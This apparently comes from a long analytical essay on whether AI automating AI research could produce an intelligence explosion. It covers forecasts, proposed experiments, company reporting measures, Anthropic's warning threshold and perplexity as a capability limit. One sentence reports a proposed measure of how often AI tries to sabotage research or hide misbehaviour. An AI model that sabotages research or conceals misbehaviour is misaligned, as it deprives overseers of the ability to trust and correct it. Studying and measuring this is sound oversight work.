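That mistake matters for the split between narrow and broad capabilities, because designing and interpreting experiments is part of AI research. If AI research requires this kind of judgement, AI can't run the loop alone until it has some, and by then it would be less narrow than in the model. If AI can instead make progress by trying many ideas and keeping whatever scores well, the loop could start sooner, but its gains might stay narrow. A sceptic can't easily argue both that AI research is too open-ended to automate and that automating it would produce only a narrow specialist.

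These failures partly reflect the choice of tasks. Epoch AI had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so the remaining tasks were ones that AI had not yet mastered. Hong and colleagues expect AI to reach the full standard on more of them as it improves.

Benchmarks show much smaller differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that the model scored a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. That three-point gap is less than three months of progress at the rate the best overall scores have risen since 2024. The larger difference is between work that is easy to grade and work that isn't, and an index of benchmarks measures that difference poorly.

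### Could a narrow system become broad?

Someone who expects superintelligence can accept all this and still argue, as Cunningham and colleagues themselves point out, that the lag would be temporary. While trying to raise its benchmark scores, a very capable narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps updating the model during use. AI could then learn a job by doing it, as a new employee does. A lack of training data would matter much less, and narrow progress could quickly become broad.

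Human learning shows that a much more efficient learning algorithm than those used to train AI today is possible. Efficiency is also fairly easy to measure, since a company could give AI unfamiliar tasks and count how many attempts it needed. AI might therefore find such an algorithm the way it finds proofs, without first having good judgement about everything else.

Cunningham and colleagues also caution that research agents might be good at steady, measurable improvements but poor at major breakthroughs, such as efficient learning in new environments. The mathematics results weaken this concern, because they include breakthroughs by any reasonable standard. But a candidate learning algorithm is much harder to check than a proof, because a company would have to train a model with it and test that model on many kinds of work.

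Even an AI that learns very efficiently needs something to learn from. In programming, it could try thousands of changes in a day and see which ones worked. But it may have to wait years, as a teacher would, to find out whether a new way of teaching children to read has helped.

Cunningham and colleagues think that without the breakthrough, we might see old mathematical puzzles solved and new materials from computational chemistry, alongside slow progress in messier fields. If one discovery did open up many fields at once, broad capability could rise very suddenly, even after years of steady improvement in the algorithms. None of the smooth growth equations would predict that jump.

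## Forecasts of a threshold and the tests that could detect one

Researchers can't tell from the growth equations whether or when a threshold will come, so they have also asked people in the field for forecasts. These forecasts are about different events, and none can replace a measurement.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews from August and September 2025. Of the 182 people invited, 25 agreed to take part. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

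Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. But interviewees also raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. This is consistent, since people can worry a lot about something they think is unlikely.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while more of the academics expected major obstacles. The difference is hard to interpret because company researchers see progress before anyone else does, but people who believe in fast progress are also more likely to take those jobs.

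The proportions don't measure opinion across the field, because Field and colleagues found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Their definition of an intelligence explosion also mixes exponential and faster-than-exponential growth. It describes AI building better AI faster each time, "resulting in exponential growth", so two participants could agree with the definition but expect different rates of growth.

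The interviewers also asked what would change people's minds. One professor named a model that could write 10,000 correct lines of code, which seems modest now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. A PhD student wanted AI to propose a new method for the later stages of training and show that it works in a large model. Another researcher suggested an AI that could train a small language model almost without help. AI could reach all of these levels of ability without the growth rate starting to rise by itself.

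### METR's pilot survey

In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked for probabilities from eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding prediction records.

The main question was whether effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

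A yes answer requires progress at three times the earlier pace for two years. The pace need not still be rising, and AI need not be the cause. A speedup caused by a huge increase in spending on chips would also count, although both groups thought that unlikely.

METR then asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. The experts were swayed more by the possibility that a panel of specialists would agree that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, they thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters still doubted it.

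The pilot was small, and answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Even with perfect data, the main question might be hard to settle. The best scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about 1.9 times as fast in 2024, and METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's pace has increased by a further factor of 1.9 since October 2025. Together, these make Anthropic's pace about 3.6 times what it was before 2024, which is more than the question requires.

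Counting doublings directly gives a different answer. Before 2024, training compute grew about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute doubled roughly three and a half times a year. At 4.5 index points per doubling, Anthropic's recent rate of 29 points a year equals 6.4 doublings, only 1.8 times the earlier rate. Under METR's definition, an imaginary panel of experts would decide such cases by judging how much economic value each model could produce.

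### Why the numbers cannot be averaged

Jack Clark of Anthropic gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20% and gave 2040 as his median date for full automation.

| Forecaster | What has to happen before 2029 | Probability |
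| --- | --- | --- |
| METR's experts | Effective compute grows three times as fast as in 2018–24, for two years | 20% |
| METR's superforecasters | The same | 8% |
| Jack Clark | AI becomes able to build its own successor | 60% |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | 20% |

The four forecasts average 27%, but that isn't the probability of any single event because the forecasts are about different events. Clark's is about a level of ability, so an AI that took as long as a human team to build its successor would satisfy it. Erdil's requires AI to reach a high level and progress to accelerate on the way there.

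Clark and Erdil may not disagree. If an explosion requires AI that can build its successor, then a 60% chance of such AI and a 20% chance of an explosion imply that such AI would have a one-in-three chance of leading to an explosion before the deadline. Averaging the two numbers would hide this estimate, which matters most for the dispute about feedback.

The forecasts were also made at different times. METR's participants answered before most of the 2026 evidence existed, including the mathematical results that helped change Patel's mind.

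Some widely shared dates are extrapolations with no probability attached. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The projection is useful for showing where the trend leads, but it assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

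### Experiments with researchers and chips

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who have both worked on estimates of algorithmic progress, think that existing data can reveal little more about the software explosion and that experiments would now be more informative. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each discovers. If chips are a severe bottleneck, even excellent researchers should discover little on a small budget.

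Cunningham and colleagues would also vary the amount of labour. Because that is expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of people. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The survey of managers would probably not detect a ceiling, because doubling the labour has nearly the same effect with or without one. Under the earlier formula for bottlenecks, with equal weights, 100 times the labour would make research 10 times as fast without a ceiling and 3.9 times as fast with one (ρ = −0.4). An experiment could detect that difference. A company can't hire 100 times as many people for a test, but it can run 100 times as many agents, so AI labour, besides being cheaper, is better suited to this experiment.

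If the extra agents achieved little, however, the cause might be a shortage of chips, or the agents might have found every improvement they were capable of finding, as in the apple-picking model. Repeating the test with a more capable AI model on the same chips would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know whether algorithms that do well in small training runs still do well in large ones. If they do, a company with a fixed supply of chips could learn most of what it needs from small experiments, as Davidson expects. The last step of this test requires a training run of the largest size, so only a few companies could carry it out.

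Their third proposal is to measure how much past progress came from better data. They think a software explosion would look less likely if data explained most of that progress. Patel drew nearly the opposite conclusion from his own comparison with Han, because he expects AI to be able to improve the data itself. The experiment would therefore have to distinguish data that AI can produce from data that requires, say, a doctor's judgement, or both sides could cite the result as support.

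### What AI companies could report

Many of the other tests need only figures that AI companies could collect about their own work, but outsiders may soon see less of that work. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep for themselves the AI systems capable of AI research, and a fifth expected a public release.

Cunningham and colleagues ask for data on the training compute of models since 2024, staff numbers by role and seniority, and gains in algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes. They also ask for the breakdown of research spending that their estimate lacked.

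The missing figure for AI workers could by itself put r above or below 1. In their method, research effort grows at the spending-weighted average of its inputs' growth rates. Suppose staff and experimental compute triple each year while compute for AI workers grows 100-fold in six months, roughly as OpenAI reported for internal coding. Research effort then grows 4.5-fold a year if AI workers account for 5% of spending, and 15-fold if they account for 20%. With efficiency growing sixfold a year, r would be about 1.2 in the first case and 0.66 in the second.

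Ord proposes that companies report their generation times. Outsiders could then see whether those times were levelling off, which would rule out a vertical asymptote. But a short record would not reveal the minimum, because times of 12, 6 and 3 months fit both a series that keeps halving and one that is about to stop falling. Companies would also need a common rule for when a generation starts, since they often develop several models at once.

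*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, most of which track how much of the research AI does and whether people can still oversee it, not how fast AI improves. The 14 include the share of research spending that goes to computing, how researchers spend their time, which actions AI may take without approval, and how often AI tries to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour. Because some of these figures are commercially sensitive, governments could collect them in confidence and publish only industry totals.

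Few of these measures are informative alone. Spending may shift from staff to computing because AI is replacing researchers, or because researchers are running larger experiments. A breakdown of computing use would distinguish these explanations. The proposal most relevant to the sceptics is a randomised comparison of people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. If people still improve the results on open-ended projects, AI self-improvement still depends on them. The sceptics would have to rely on arguments about diminishing returns or bottlenecks if AI alone does as well.

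Outsiders can run some tests. In April 2026, METR sorted the improvements in the public NanoGPT contest into those made by people and those made by AI agents. This shows who is finding improvements on one small task, but most of the research that contributes to AI self-improvement is private.

The table lists the results of these tests that would best fit each of the three main positions, although not everyone who holds a position would accept every entry for it.

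| Test | Sudden explosion | Faster progress without a sudden break | Modest self-improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time per doubling of efficiency, with staff and chips fixed | Falls quickly once research is automated | Falls over several years | Rises |
| Generation times | Fall to days or less | Fall, then level off | Stay long because of training and experiments |
| 100 times as many agents on the same chips | Research about 10 times as fast, or more | A large gain that grows with each new model | A small gain that soon runs out |
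| AI alone against people with AI | AI alone soon does as well | AI catches up one kind of task at a time | People still improve the results |

The test in the first row is the most direct, but no company is likely to freeze hiring and chip purchases to run it. Researchers would instead have to estimate the effect of those inputs and subtract it, which makes the spending data important.

### Anthropic's early-warning level

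Anthropic's safety policy includes a warning threshold for automated AI research, based on the pace of progress. The August edition of the company's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to this threshold among the changes to the policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automation rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs.

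In August, Anthropic placed itself below this level. Its private central estimate was just under 2, according to Brinsa, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the warning level. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February edition, agreed that the risk was low but found Anthropic's supporting evidence inadequate.

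By November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed it.

Part of this dispute is over whether Anthropic is at 1.9 or 2.1, and METR's estimate is too uncertain to show which. The second condition is also open to dispute. On METR's central figures, AI alone has made progress only about 1.7 times as fast. A policy that required AI to double the pace by itself would not yet apply, but Anthropic's policy requires only a plausible attribution to AI.

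A doubled pace is also weaker evidence of an explosion than it sounds, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself could produce it. This is an advantage in an early warning, because a company that waited for proof of self-sustaining acceleration would have little time left to respond.

Cotra argues that if the pace of AI progress has doubled, researchers' productivity has risen by far more. Because training compute also contributes to progress, the search for better algorithms must be going perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in that search, labour must have become up to nine times as productive. Easy improvements have also been running out faster, which brings Cotra's estimate to about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain in the staff's informal polls.

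The match is less impressive in Forethought's model, which allows for duplicated effort. In that model, the same speed-up in algorithms would require researchers to become roughly 20 to 40 times as productive. Either the staff are underestimating AI's help, which seems unlikely, or algorithmic progress has sped up by less than a factor of 2, or the model is too pessimistic about how much extra labour helps.

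Cotra's argument suggests a test for 2027. When progress speeds up, new ideas get harder to find sooner, but the number of human researchers still grows at about its old rate. AI's help therefore has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. If Anthropic's progress slows back towards its old rate while computing grows as before, the feedback is weak. If the pace keeps rising well past 2, self-sustaining acceleration becomes much more plausible, although a surge in spending could also raise the pace.

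### Perplexity as a common yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Such an agreement needs a measure that every company can use. They suggested using perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

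Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each token, the model assigns a probability to the one that actually comes next. Over a text of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a text has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Measuring perplexity takes little compute and no human graders, and unlike with most benchmarks, there are always harder tasks left for a model to improve on.

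Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures on 4 December and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. METR had rejected perplexity as the measure for its 2025 survey because it does not capture improvements from later training, such as those behind reasoning models.

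Patel, in making the case for automated research, treats the same measure as a strength because AI can improve a model's predictions without waiting for a person to judge them. That makes sense for a research target, since companies want the number to improve. If the same number were used to set a limit, companies would want to become more capable without improving it. One researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw this as a problem with any fixed limit, because a more concrete rule is also further removed from the danger it stands for.

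Kaplan's third objection is the most serious problem for detecting an explosion this way. A company that had reached the limit could use its next chips for reinforcement learning, which seems to have driven much of the faster progress since 2024. Its models could then become much better at AI research while their perplexity hardly changed.
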